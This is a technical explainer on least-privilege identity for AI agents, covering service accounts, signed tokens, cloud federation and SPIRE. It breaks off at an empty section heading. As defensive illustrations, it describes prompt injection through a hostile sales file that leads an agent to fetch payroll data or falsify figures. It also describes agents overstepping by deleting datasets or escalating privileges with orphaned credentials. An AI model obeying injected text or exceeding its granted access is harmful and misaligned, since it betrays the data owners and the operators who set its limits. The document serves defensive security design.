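# Least-privilege identity for AI agents: service accounts, federated tokens and how to check them

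## Agents, service accounts and tokens: the basics

Least-privilege identity for AI agents is the practice of giving each agent its own account in the systems it uses, with the permissions its task needs and as little else as possible. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools or services until its task ends. Those services hold files, databases or customer records and reject callers they do not recognise, so every agent needs an identity they accept. Before agents became common, cloud operators met this need for ordinary software by giving each program a named account with no human login. The program exchanges a signed statement of its identity for a credential that soon expires. An agent can use the same method, but its operators face an added difficulty because they cannot list in advance everything it will try to do.

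For example, a sales team might run a reporting agent every Friday in a Kubernetes cluster, a pool of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts and supervises packaged programs. The agent reads the week's sales files from one storage bucket, `sales-exports` (a bucket is a named store of files at a cloud provider). It has a language model summarise the files, then writes a few rows to one table, `weekly_summary`, in a cloud database. The same cloud account also holds payroll files and other teams' tables, which the agent has no reason to access.

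### The agent loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples of security standards in use. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for that centre, describe an agentic architecture as one that takes in instructions, fetches further context on the strength of them, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. The agent and the model may go back and forth many times within one task. For the reporting agent, one turn of the loop goes like this:

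1. The agent's code assembles a context for the model: standing instructions, the task, a description of each available tool, and a record of the run so far.
2. The model returns text. This may be a finished answer, or it may name a tool and its arguments, for instance a read of `week-02.csv` in `sales-exports`.
3. The agent's code turns that text into a real request to the storage service, attaches a credential and sends it.
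4. The service checks the credential and returns either the file or a refusal. The code adds whatever came back to the context, and the loop starts again.

Ordinary code uses the credential at step 3 to call the bucket. The model only produces text, so it doesn't need to see the credential, although a careless deployment may leave it in a configuration file that one of the agent's tools can open. Step 4 creates a different risk because the file's contents enter the same context as the operator's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart.

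Most agents hold several credentials, because the company that hosts the model requires one and so does each additional tool. Many agents reach their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and calling them. As Booth and colleagues note, MCP relies on existing identity standards for authentication and for delegating rights, so the same questions about credentials arise whether or not an agent uses it.

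### Principals, roles and credentials

A principal is an identity to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. An accountant with a password is a principal, and so is a service account, which is a named principal for software, with no human login. The agent runs under the cluster's `reporting-agent` service account.

That account exists only inside the cluster. The cloud side uses a role, which is a set of permissions that an admitted principal may take on for a limited time. An administrator attaches two policies to the role. The trust policy determines which identity tokens can be used to obtain it, in this case only those that name the cluster's `reporting-agent` account. The permission policy determines what the holder may then do, in this case read objects in `sales-exports` and add rows to `weekly_summary`. A mistake in either policy can undermine the other. For example,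 even these narrow permissions protect very little if the trust policy lets every program in the cluster take on the role.

Authentication establishes which principal is calling, and authorization determines whether that principal may perform the requested action. If the reporting agent requests a payroll file, authentication succeeds but authorization fails, as the agent's owner intends.

A credential is something a principal presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a key, a certificate or a token. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Proof-of-possession tokens also require the presenter to show that it controls a particular private key, so a copied token is useless on its own. An API key, a long random string that many services issue to their customers, works like a bearer token and typically remains valid until somebody deletes it.

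### Inside an identity token

An identity token is a signed statement by an issuer that names a workload, the intended recipient and an expiry time. (A workload is any running software that must identify itself to other software; an agent is one kind.) The usual format is the one that Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined for the Internet Engineering Task Force. In transit a signed JWT is a run of characters in three parts with dots between them: a header that names the signing algorithm, the claims, and the signature. The encoding hides nothing, and anyone who gets hold of such a token can read its claims. The reporting agent's token might decode to this:

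```json
{
  "iss": "oidc.cluster-7.example",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:reports:reporting-agent",
  "aud": "cloud-token-service",
  "exp": 1800000000
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the cluster that signed the token; a real cluster would use a full web address here. The subject (`sub`) is the service account, `reporting-agent`, in a part of the cluster set aside for reports. The audience (`aud`) is the token's intended recipient. Without an audience, any service that received the token could present it elsewhere and pose as the agent. The expiry time (`exp`) is given in seconds since the start of 1970; here it is 08:00 UTC on 15 January 2027.

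The JWT standard doesn't require any of these claims, so the recipient has to require them. It checks the signature against the issuer's public key and confirms that it trusts the issuer, that the audience claim identifies it as the intended recipient, and that the token has not expired. It then compares the subject with the trust policy.

OpenID Connect (OIDC) is an authentication protocol built on the OAuth 2.0 standard for authorization tokens. It gives issuers a consistent way to state, in an identity token, who has authenticated. Under OIDC, each issuer also publishes its public keys at a predictable address, so a cloud provider can check a token's signature without first sharing a secret with the cluster.

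Once the checks pass, the provider returns a short-lived credential for the role. In this arrangement, called federation, one system accepts identity tokens signed by another and issues its own credentials in return.

A valid signature proves that the cluster made this statement about `reporting-agent`, but not that `reporting-agent` is the party presenting it, because an ordinary JWT is itself a bearer token. Nor does the signature show what the agent will do next. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agents, distinguish the identity of a model (its trained weights), of an agent (its prompt, settings and tools), of a workload (one running process) and of a delegated grant (authority that traces back to a person or organisation). The token above identifies a workload, so if somebody swapped the model or rewrote the agent's instructions, the next token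 would still carry the same issuer, subject and audience.

### Least privilege and reach

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the rule for how much a principal should be able to do: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published nearly the same sentence a year earlier in a paper on the Multics operating system, which Seamons (2017) quotes in his lecture slides. That version covered every program but only "privileged" users.

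To apply least privilege, somebody has to know what access the job needs. For conventional software, a developer can go through the code and list the calls. The reporting agent is nearly as easy, because its task is narrow. It is harder for an agent told to "find out why sales fell in the north", which might reasonably need the returns database, the price list or the marketing calendar, and no one can tell which until it is under way. Booth and colleagues pose the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

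An agent may also be able to do more than an administrator has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has an entry for the set of objects that a principal may currently access directly. An agent's reach is wider and includes every action on every resource that it can bring about, directly or through further credentials it can obtain. Suppose somebody saved a database password in a spreadsheet in `sales-exports`. The agent's permission policy still has two lines, but its reach now includes that database. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on weak identity practices, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that even under strict limits, an agent may come across orphaned credentials and use them to escalate its privileges.

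### Injection, overstepping and theft

Three different troubles can turn an agent's identity to harm, and a control that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

In prompt injection, the agent reads text that contains instructions and the model follows them. A file in `sales-exports` might include an instruction to fetch the payroll files as well, or to report the northern region's sales at twice their value. The agent then uses its own valid credential, from its own machine, to pursue a goal that an outsider chose. This makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The permission policy described above stops the agent from reading the payroll files, but it doesn't stop the false sales figure, because the agent needs to write to the table to do its job.

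An agent can overstep without an attacker's involvement if it misreads its task or finds a route to the goal that its operator would have forbidden. Fisher and Galluzzo describe agents that follow broad instructions by probing several paths at once and, given broad access, may delete entire datasets or codebases. The reporting agent might notice duplicate rows in `weekly_summary` and decide to clear the table before writing to it. A role that can add rows but not delete them prevents this, whatever the agent's reasoning.

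In credential theft, someone copies the credential from a log or a file and uses it elsewhere. This can happen even when the agent behaves correctly. The thief doesn't need a language model, isn't bound by the limits in the agent's code, and can keep using the credential until it expires or someone revokes it.

Short lifetimes and proof of possession make stolen credentials harder to use. They do very little about injection or overstepping, since the agent can obtain a fresh credential whenever it needs one. Filters for hostile text address only injection. The permission policy is the only control here that limits all three, and it limits them only to what the role allows. A reader commenting on NIST's post objected that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with the permissions it has. That seems right, and the doubled sales figure is an example.

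In the logs, a stolen credential may show up as calls from an unfamiliar network address, whereas each call from an agent that has been prompt-injected or is overstepping looks like the agent's normal work.

### How agents usually start out

The available figures suggest that few deployments begin with separate identities for agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys. They took these figures from another publication, so the figures are better used as a rough indication than as a measurement.

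A developer who builds the reporting agent in an afternoon might paste a storage key that four other scripts already use into its configuration file, because that works immediately. The key opens every bucket in the account and has no expiry date. The provider's log records all five programs under one name, and if the key leaks, the team cannot revoke it without stopping all five.

NIST objects to nearly every part of this. Shared credentials make it impossible to establish afterwards who carried out a transaction. Static keys do not prove identity, since any person or service with the key can make the call, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. Some providers let the owner restrict a key to certain operations, so the post overgeneralizes when it says that API keys give broad, unscoped access, but a key from an afternoon's work is unlikely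 to have such restrictions.

The other quick route is a borrowed login, where the developer runs the agent on her laptop under her own account. The agent can then open whatever she can open, and the logs attribute its actions to her. Fisher and Galluzzo say this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it. A borrowed login also makes injection much more dangerous, because a hostile line in a sales file could lead the agent to misuse anything the developer's account can reach, whereas the narrow role could reach only one bucket and one table.

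Newer authorization systems do not automatically fix these problems. An organisation can stop using API keys and still give its agents overly broad roles, and the post lists broadly scoped access as a separate weak practice.

A common remedy is to ask a person to approve each step, but the post also counts heavy reliance on this as a weakness. Users who are asked constantly learn to click "allow" without reading. Attackers exploit the same habit when they flood a victim with login prompts until the victim approves one. MCP also lets an agent ask its user for more input during a task, and an agent could use this to request a password. The MCP specification warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

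NIST recommends treating agents as entities with their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the user or system that operates them. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that organisations can already issue tightly scoped tokens with a restricted audience. For handling tokens, they point to a NIST guideline that was still a draft in August. NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September.

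The more ambitious effort is the NCCoE project that the February concept paper proposed. Its authors confined it to agents inside enterprises, where the operator controls both the agent and the systems it reaches, and put off the problem of outside agents from untrusted sources. Comments closed on 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference talk, puts the formal responses at more than 600. The centre has since released a summary of them through an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

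Those comments fed into ten design tenets, which Booth and three co-authors (2026) published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets make every agent an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The centre plans to finish with a practice guide containing example implementations from its laboratory.

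## Giving each agent an identity of its own

An agent has a dedicated identity when nothing else authenticates as the same principal. No person logs in under its account, and no script or other agent uses its key. The reporting agent meets this condition if only its own process can obtain tokens for `reporting-agent`. The afternoon version doesn't, because it uses the shared storage key.

With dedicated identities, a team can limit each agent's permissions to its own task, see from the logs which agent acted, and shut one agent off while the others keep working. The team still has to restrict each account's permissions after creating it. If it creates five accounts and makes each one an administrator, it gets clearer logs and can shut agents off individually, but it doesn't reduce the damage each agent can do.

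### What a shared account costs

Let P_i be the set of permissions that agent i needs. If n agents share one account and all of them have to work, the account must hold at least the union of their needs:

U = P_1 ∪ P_2 ∪ … ∪ P_n

When agents share an account, each one holds every permission that any of them needs. If five agents each need one common permission, such as writing to a shared log, and three that no other agent needs, the shared account must have 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 permissions, and each agent can use all 16. With its own account, each agent would hold 4.

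More generally, if n agents have c permissions in common and each needs k private ones, a shared account gives every agent c + nk permissions, while separate accounts give each agent c + k. Adding a sixth agent to the shared account would give three more permissions to each of the existing five, whose owners may never hear about it. If the agents all need nearly the same things, k is close to zero and sharing adds few extra permissions, but the team still loses separate logs and the ability to switch off one agent without the others.

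These counts weight all permissions equally, but the right to delete a database is riskier than a dozen rights to read. They also leave out combinations of permissions. An injected instruction that steals data typically needs one permission to read something valuable and another to put it where the attacker can see it. Four permissions make 6 pairs and sixteen make 120, and in 90 of those 120 no single agent needs both permissions. Most of those 90 pairs will be harmless, but one might combine the right to read the payroll files with the right to publish a web page.

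Agents can still share some access even when a product gives each one its own account. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID creates agent accounts from a template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has no credentials of its own and relies on the blueprint to acquire its tokens. Agents also inherit the OAuth permissions that an administrator grants to their blueprint, so if the administrator adds a permission there that only one agent needs, the others get it too. The administrator can avoid this by granting the access directly to that agent identity, through what Microsoft calls an access package.

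Owners and sponsors can disable an agent, but disabling a blueprint disables every agent identity made from it, according to Semperis, a security vendor. If someone steals the blueprint's credential, disabling one agent probably won't be enough, because the thief could request tokens for the others. It therefore makes sense for agents to share a blueprint only if they need the same inherited permissions and can all stop at once.

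Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data, logs an agent identity's requests as those of an application, with the agent's identifier attached. According to Microsoft, an investigator has to join these records with the sign-in logs to find out whether the application is an agent.

### What counts as one agent

So far "each agent" has meant one deployed program, but a company could also give an identity to a model, a chat channel, a single run or a helper that an agent starts. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), Warp's *Federated identity tokens* and the current documentation of Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS describe different choices. Claude Tag is an assistant that works inside Slack, a workplace chat service, and Warp's Oz runs coding agents.

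| Product | What one identity stands for | Where its access comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag (Anthropic) | One private channel, or all public channels together | Bundles of connections that an administrator attaches |
| Oz (Warp) | By default the user or service account behind the run | The cloud provider's policy for that token subject |
| Entra Agent ID (Microsoft) | One agent account made from a blueprint | The blueprint, plus direct grants |
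| Agent Identity (Google Cloud) | One deployed agent | Permissions granted to the agent's own name |
| AgentCore Identity (AWS) | One agent, wherever it runs | Cloud roles, OAuth tokens or API keys |

None of these products assigns identities by model. Otsuka and colleagues observe that two deployments of the same weights have the same model-level identity even when they behave differently. If identities were assigned by model, a company whose reporting agent and coding agent call the same model would have one principal for both, which is in effect a shared account.

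It is harder to separate two runs of the same agent for different customers. Suppose an agency runs the reporting agent for two competing retailers. If both runs use `reporting-agent`, its role must be able to read both retailers' files, and a malicious instruction in one retailer's file could lead the agent to open the other's. The obvious fix is to give every run its own identity, and Oz comes close to offering this. A script inside a run can request an identity token, which Warp binds to that run. The token lasts an hour unless the script requests a different lifetime. By default, however, its subject is something like `user:my-user-id`, so a policy that checks only the subject can't distinguish two runs for the same user. The script can instead build the subject from other components, including the team, environment, agent name and run ID.

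A run's ID doesn't exist until the run starts, so nobody can write it into a policy in advance. Warp's example uses the team and the environment, and the agency could do the same, with one environment and one cloud role per retailer. It could still add the run's ID for people reading the logs, as long as the policy can match the first part of the subject and ignore the rest. A workable rule is to separate identities wherever permissions should differ. Runs with identical permissions can share an account, and a run ID in the log is enough to tell them apart.

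### One identity per channel

Anthropic's Claude Tag gives each channel its own access. When three engineers and a product manager steer one agent in a channel, no single person's permissions are the right ones, and the agent may still be working after the person who asked has logged off. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, listed this as an unsolved problem because no popular protocol supported agents that serve a group whose members have different permissions. Claude Tag avoids the problem by giving everyone in the channel the same capability. Direct messages run on the user's own account instead.

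A channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's profile allows that. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary for agents that work with teams. Whoever adds people to a private channel is therefore in effect granting them access to the repository, perhaps unknowingly. Administrators can limit the profile to what the least-privileged member may see, and on Enterprise plans they can restrict who may use Claude. A planned addition would also check the requesting user's permissions.

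All public channels in a workspace share one identity, so access an administrator grants it for one public channel is available in the others. The post's advice on how much access to grant is mixed. It reports that the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access at the start and cut it back later. It then recommends starting with a baseline profile in a few channels and adding one grant at a time, which, unlike the first approach, follows least privilege.

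The boundary between channels is also much clearer inside Claude Tag than outside it. On GitHub, all its pull requests come from the same Claude GitHub App, with a link back to the Slack thread. In other services, according to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, actions appear under whichever service account an administrator set up. If two channels share a data-warehouse account, the warehouse's log doesn't show which channel an action came from, and the account must have every permission that either channel needs. Giving each channel its own warehouse account would fix both problems.

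### Deleted names and spawned helpers

Suppose someone deletes a private channel called `legal` and a colleague creates a new one with the same name and different members. The new members inherit the old channel's access if the agent's identity depends on the channel's name, but start with none if it depends on an internal number that the system never reuses. An administrator can check which applies by deleting and recreating a test channel with a harmless connection.

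Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* describes a principal made up of the organisation, project, region and service name. Deleting an agent leaves the permissions that refer to it in the policies as inactive grants. The principal's format suggests that a different program deployed later in the same place under the same name would match them. The reporting agent has this weakness too, because its token's subject, `system:serviceaccount:reports:reporting-agent`, contains only names. Entra generates an identifier for each agent identity and treats the display name as a changeable label, so a new agent with an old name should not receive the old agent's grants.

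Some agents launch helper agents that act on the parent agent's credentials. Karthik Rampalli described this arrangement at a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. According to the IETF minutes, all the helpers' requests appear to come from the parent. Another participant asked how helpers could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Copying the token alone wouldn't work, but a helper that runs inside the parent's process could presumably use the parent's key.

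By the rule above, a helper can keep using the parent's account if it does the same work on the same data, but it needs its own account if it should have fewer permissions. If the reporting agent starts one helper per sales file, each helper needs to read only its own file. A hostile file could still make the helper return a false summary, but it couldn't make the helper write to `weekly_summary` directly. Creating a separate account doesn't determine how the parent delegates part of its authority to the helper.

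### Is an agent simply a workload?

The vendors also classify agent identities differently. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* presents an agent identity as a new, first-class type of principal, whereas AWS implements it as a workload identity with extra attributes.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents are workloads and, since they call services over a network like any other software, can use the same identity layers. These are an identifier, a credential cryptographically bound to that identifier, a way to issue and renew the credential, and authentication, authorization and monitoring on top. The draft is known as AIMS, after the Agent Identity Management System it describes, a set of functions that a company may spread over several products. Its six authors work for identity, security and cloud companies and for OpenAI.

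Under AIMS, every agent must have exactly one identifier, which is unique within its organisation's trust domain and stays the same for as long as the identity lasts. The identifier may be a SPIFFE ID, a web-style address from the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, an established standard for naming workloads and issuing them credentials. AIMS is meant to stop companies from inventing incompatible "AI" protocols for problems that existing standards already solve, but it adds some rules for agents, such as keeping credentials away from the model.

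AIMS is not yet a standard. It has been brought to WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, but the group's chairs wrote "No call for adoption yet" in their slides for the July IETF meeting.

By 9 September, the IETF listed the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as adopted by the group and replaced by a successor under the group's name. The adopted text is a starting point, and the group may still rewrite any of it.

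Most speakers at the July meeting supported the work, but a few disputed its premise. According to the IETF minutes, one said the draft "conflates definition", and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. The second speaker gave the example of an agent with only a client ID and a secret, which are little more than a username and password for software. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) records that one of the chairs had asked at an earlier session what it means for an agent to look like a workload.

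Yaron Sheffer supports the draft but raised a more practical objection in a review reproduced in *Re*, a mailing-list reply (Bu, 2026). Workload identity suits agents that a company builds and runs itself, but a company that rents an agent from a vendor may be unable to check what is running, put credentials into it or control when its identity ends.

South makes a related point, that SPIFFE relies on control of the infrastructure where the workload runs, and calls the traditional service account insufficient for agents. An agent's identity should include details of its model, version and capabilities, so that a service can judge the risk of admitting it. It should also have an owner and a formal beginning and end, like an employee's account. Identity vendors have built products along these lines, and Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* calls its per-agent identity "a more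 secure principal than service accounts" because it is tied to the agent's lifecycle. This is only a partial advantage, because the old grants remain after the agent is gone.

The two positions differ less than they appear to. Jeff Lombardo co-wrote both documents, and South expects most enterprises to start with an "enhanced service account", a workload identity whose token also names the agent's model, provider and version. A service could use that token to detect when someone had swapped the reporting agent's model, provided the issuer keeps those fields accurate.

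For an agent that a company runs on its own machines, AIMS seems more persuasive about authentication. The service needs to know which program is calling, and existing standards can establish that. South's side mostly adds a management record with an owner, a purpose and an end date, which a company can also keep for an ordinary service account. The case for something new is stronger for rented agents, because the company doesn't control the infrastructure that AIMS depends on.

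### Owners, numbers and retirement

Giving each agent its own identity adds to the large number of identities that enterprises already have. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in enterprises, which found 144 of them for every human identity. Most of these presumably belong to ordinary software rather than agents, but they all need to be reviewed.

A company with fifty agents needs fifty accounts if each program gets one. If each agent runs twenty times a day and every run gets its own account and grants, the company would create 365,000 accounts a year, which is another reason to attach permissions to something longer-lived than a run. A run ID that appears only in a token and a log can identify each run without adding an account to review.

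Each account also needs someone who can say whether the agent is still needed. Microsoft requires every agent identity and blueprint to have at least one sponsor, who is accountable for the agent. An optional owner handles its technical settings. A sponsor can be a group, which helps when an employee leaves. South describes a proposal to extend SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and remove staff accounts across many applications, to cover agents and record their owners. A central list still has to include every agent, but AWS keeps a separate agent directory for each cloud account, so a company with thirty AWS accounts has thirty lists to combine.

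An orphaned account is one that outlives its agent or owner. Revoking the agent's current credentials doesn't remove the account, because, as South warns, the registration and trust relationships may remain. The company also has to delete the identity in the central system and tell every connected service to purge it. But Sheffer asks in a review that a retired agent's identifier remain available for investigations. A company can do both by removing the identifier from every access list and keeping it in an archive. Sheffer also complained that AIMS didn't cover retirement, and the July version by Kasselman and colleagues still lists only two credential phases, first issue and renewal.

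For the reporting agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Stop the Friday schedule and any copy of the agent that is still running.
2. Remove the agent's subject from the cloud role's trust policy, then delete the role if nothing else uses it.
3. Search the bucket, the database and any outside services for grants or keys that belonged to the agent, and remove them.
4. Delete the `reporting-agent` account in the cluster.
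5. Archive its name, owner and dates of use, and don't give the name to another agent.

The order matters because the trust policy identifies the agent by name. If the team deleted the cluster account first and forgot the role, anyone who could create accounts in the `reports` part of the cluster could create a new `reporting-agent` and get the old one's access.

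## How an agent exchanges a platform identity for a cloud role

When the reporting agent starts, its program contains no cloud key or password. A few seconds later, it has a credential that lets it read a file from `sales-exports`.

Kubernetes runs the agent in a pod, its unit for a running copy of a packaged program. The pod runs on a node, which is one of the cluster's machines, under the supervision of a program called the kubelet. A central API server keeps the record of which pods exist and where they run. If the pod starts at 07:00 UTC on 15 January 2027, these steps lead to the first storage read:

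1. The cluster assigns the pod to a node. The pod's definition names the service account `reporting-agent`.
2. The node's kubelet asks the API server for a token for this pod. The API server checks that the pod is on that node, signs a token with the cluster's private key and returns it.
3. The kubelet writes the token to a file inside the pod, and the agent's code reads the file.
4. The agent's code sends the token to the cloud's token service, along with the name of the role it is requesting.
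5. The token service obtains the cluster's public keys, verifies the token's signature and claims, compares them with the role's trust policy and returns a temporary credential.
6. The agent's code uses that credential to request `week-02.csv`. The storage service checks the credential, then the role's permission policy, and returns the file.

By step 6, the storage service identifies the agent only by its role. It never receives the cluster's token or contacts the cluster, so a mistake at the start can pass every later check. If the pod's definition names a more powerful account by mistake, the API server signs a valid token for that account, and the cloud will accept it for that account's role.

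### What Kubernetes checks before it signs

The relevant part of the pod's definition might look like this:

```yaml
spec:
  serviceAccountName: reporting-agent
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: reporting-agent:14
    volumeMounts:
    - name: cloud-token
      mountPath: /var/run/secrets/cloud
  volumes:
  - name: cloud-token
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          path: token
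          audience: cloud-token-service
          expirationSeconds: 3600
```

The last six lines request a projected service-account token, which Kubernetes delivers as a file. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the kubelet requests the token, stores it at the given path and replaces it before it expires. The agent's code only has to reread the file periodically.

The kubelet requests these tokens with its own credentials. *KEP-1205*, the Kubernetes design proposal for the tokens, lets it request them only for pods running on its node and requires each token to be bound to a particular pod. A kubelet therefore can't request the payroll job's token if that job runs on another machine.

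A full token also contains the names and unique identifiers of the pod, the node and the service account. A service that can check the account's identifier in its rules could tell a recreated `reporting-agent` from the old one, which it can't do from the subject alone.

None of this verifies the code inside the pod. If someone replaces the agent's image (its packaged program) or swaps the model, the token's subject stays the same.

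The account field is also easy to forget. A pod whose definition omits it runs as the `default` account of its namespace, the part of the cluster it belongs to. If an administrator lets that account take on a cloud role, every pod in the namespace that omits the field gets the role.

Agents outside Kubernetes can get a token from the cloud's metadata server, a service the cloud provides to each virtual machine. In OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud*, the sample request to Google's metadata server includes an audience and a fixed header but no secret. Google returns a signed token for the service account attached to the machine. Another program on the same machine could presumably make the same request, so the token identifies the machine more reliably than it identifies the agent.

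### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIRE, the reference implementation of the SPIFFE naming standard, can distinguish between programs on one machine. It works in Kubernetes, on the large clouds' virtual machines and on a company's own hardware. Before it issues an identity, SPIRE checks facts about the machine and then about the process. These checks are called attestation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* makes the same division, between the infrastructure a workload runs on and how the workload got there.

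A central SPIRE server signs the identity documents, called SVIDs, which are either JWTs or certificates. A helper program on each node distributes them. (SPIRE calls this helper an agent, although it involves no language model.) If the reporting agent ran on an AWS virtual machine, node attestation would go like this, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*:

1. The helper obtains an identity document for the machine from AWS.
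2. It sends the document to the SPIRE server. Certificates configured in advance let the helper confirm that it has reached the right server.
3. The server asks AWS to validate the document, and may ask for further facts such as the machine's tags.
4. The server issues the helper an SVID of its own and sends it the registration entries that it is authorised to use.

A registration entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with selectors, the properties that a process must have to receive that ID. The entry for the reporting agent might require a certain Unix user and program path. Once the helper has its entries, it can carry out workload attestation:

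1. The agent's code connects to the helper through a local socket and requests an identity, without presenting any credential.
2. The helper asks the operating system's kernel which process is calling.
3. It looks up that process's properties. On a Kubernetes node it can ask the kubelet for the namespace and service account.
4. It compares the properties with its registration entries and returns the SVID that matches.

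*Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) points out that this socket is unauthenticated by design, so the helper and the workload have to be on the same host. A process could put any name in a request, but it can't easily change what the kernel reports about it unless it has already taken over the machine.

A company with one Kubernetes cluster may not need SPIRE as well. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes an installation with a helper on every Kubernetes node that runs a workload. SPIRE can verify those nodes by checking their Kubernetes service-account tokens with the cluster, but this still requires trusting the cluster. A projected token seems sufficient for the reporting agent. SPIRE is more useful to a company whose agents run across several clusters and clouds, because it can name them all in one scheme and apply finer checks to each process.

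SPIRE's usual selectors describe how a process was started, not whether somebody has tampered with the machine it runs on. Segat describes an experimental plugin that partly addresses this by letting SPIRE issue identities on a node only if Keylime, a separate tool, has verified the integrity of the node's startup and running software. The plugin wouldn't detect a hostile instruction in a sales file, because the agent's code would be unchanged.

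### How the cloud verifies the token

The administrator registers the cluster as an issuer beforehand, and at step 5 the token service uses only the public keys belonging to that registration. If it followed the issuer address inside the token instead, an attacker could sign a token with their own key and name their own server as the issuer.

The token service usually gets the keys through OIDC discovery. It adds `/.well-known/openid-configuration` to the registered address and fetches a short document that gives the location of the key set. The service then uses the key ID (`kid`) in the token's header to pick the matching public key, and verifies the signature with it.

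Both addresses must be reachable from outside, but many companies keep the Kubernetes API server on a private network. Kubernetes lets them publish a copy of the keys elsewhere and put the copy's location in the discovery document. On EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, AWS hosts a public discovery endpoint for each cluster, according to EKS Workshop.

The token service then checks the token's claims. All three large clouds follow this outline but arrange the parts differently. Segat traces the term "workload identity federation" to Google Cloud in 2021 and describes it as a vendor-driven practice rather than a single standard. The function is older than the term, as AWS added support for OIDC federation in 2014, according to its *IAM roles for service accounts*.

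### AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

In AWS, the agent's code calls the AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity operation. The call requires no AWS credentials, according to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, so an agent can start with none. The call must include the role's identifier, the identity token and a session name. AWS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. The agent's code signs its storage requests with the secret key without sending the key itself, but anyone who copied all three values could still use them.

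The caller chooses the session name, so an investigator should not rely on it to identify the caller unless the trust policy restricts it. AWS can also log the subject from the identity token, which is better evidence because AWS has verified the token's signature.

Developers rarely write this call by hand. On EKS, AWS's software libraries exchange the service-account token automatically unless they find older credentials first. AWS offers a second way to give EKS workloads a role, called EKS Pod Identities.

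In Google Cloud, a role is a set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal. The principal doesn't assume the role for a session, as it does in AWS. The administrator creates a workload identity pool and adds a provider to it for each outside issuer. An attribute mapping converts the token's claims into Google's fields. Typically it copies `sub` into `google.subject`, which then identifies the agent in grants and Google's audit logs.

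The agent can then reach the bucket in two ways. With direct resource access, the administrator grants the agent's federated identity permission to read objects in `sales-exports`, and Google's token works on the bucket directly. With service account impersonation, the administrator grants that permission to a Google service account and allows the federated identity to act as it. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with AWS or Azure VMs* recommends direct access and reserves impersonation for services that don't fully support federated identities. Direct access also leaves one fewer account to review.

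Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with Kubernetes* covers clusters on AWS, Azure or a company's own machines. GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, has federation built in and offers the same choice of tokens. Google Cloud returns a federated access token by default, but an administrator can configure GKE to exchange it for a service account's token.

A workload doesn't always need a JWT to prove its identity. Google can also accept ordinary AWS credentials and check with AWS who holds them. OpenAI's exchange doesn't accept those credentials, according to OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS*, but it does accept JWTs from AWS and projected tokens from EKS.

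In Azure, the administrator attaches a federated credential to an application registration or to a managed identity, which is Azure's closest equivalent to a service account. The federated credential records the issuer, subject and audience that a token must have, and contains no secret. The agent's code sends its token to Microsoft Entra, Azure's identity service, instead of a password or certificate. Entra returns an access token for that application or managed identity.

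| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the cluster is registered | OIDC identity provider | Provider in a workload identity pool | Issuer named in a federated credential |
| Where the acceptance rule is | Trust policy of the role | Condition on the provider, plus grants naming the identity | The federated credential |
| What the agent's code sends | Token, role and session name | Token and provider name | Token and the ID of the application or managed identity |
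| What comes back | Access key ID, secret key and session token | Access token for the federated identity, which a second exchange can turn into a service account's token | Entra access token |
| What holds the permissions | The role | The federated identity or the service account | The application or managed identity |

For the reporting agent, these differences matter mostly when something goes wrong. To find out why the agent can read a bucket in AWS, an administrator looks at the role. In Google Cloud, the access may come from a grant on the bucket itself, to a principal that doesn't appear in the list of service accounts.

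### The same exchange with a model provider

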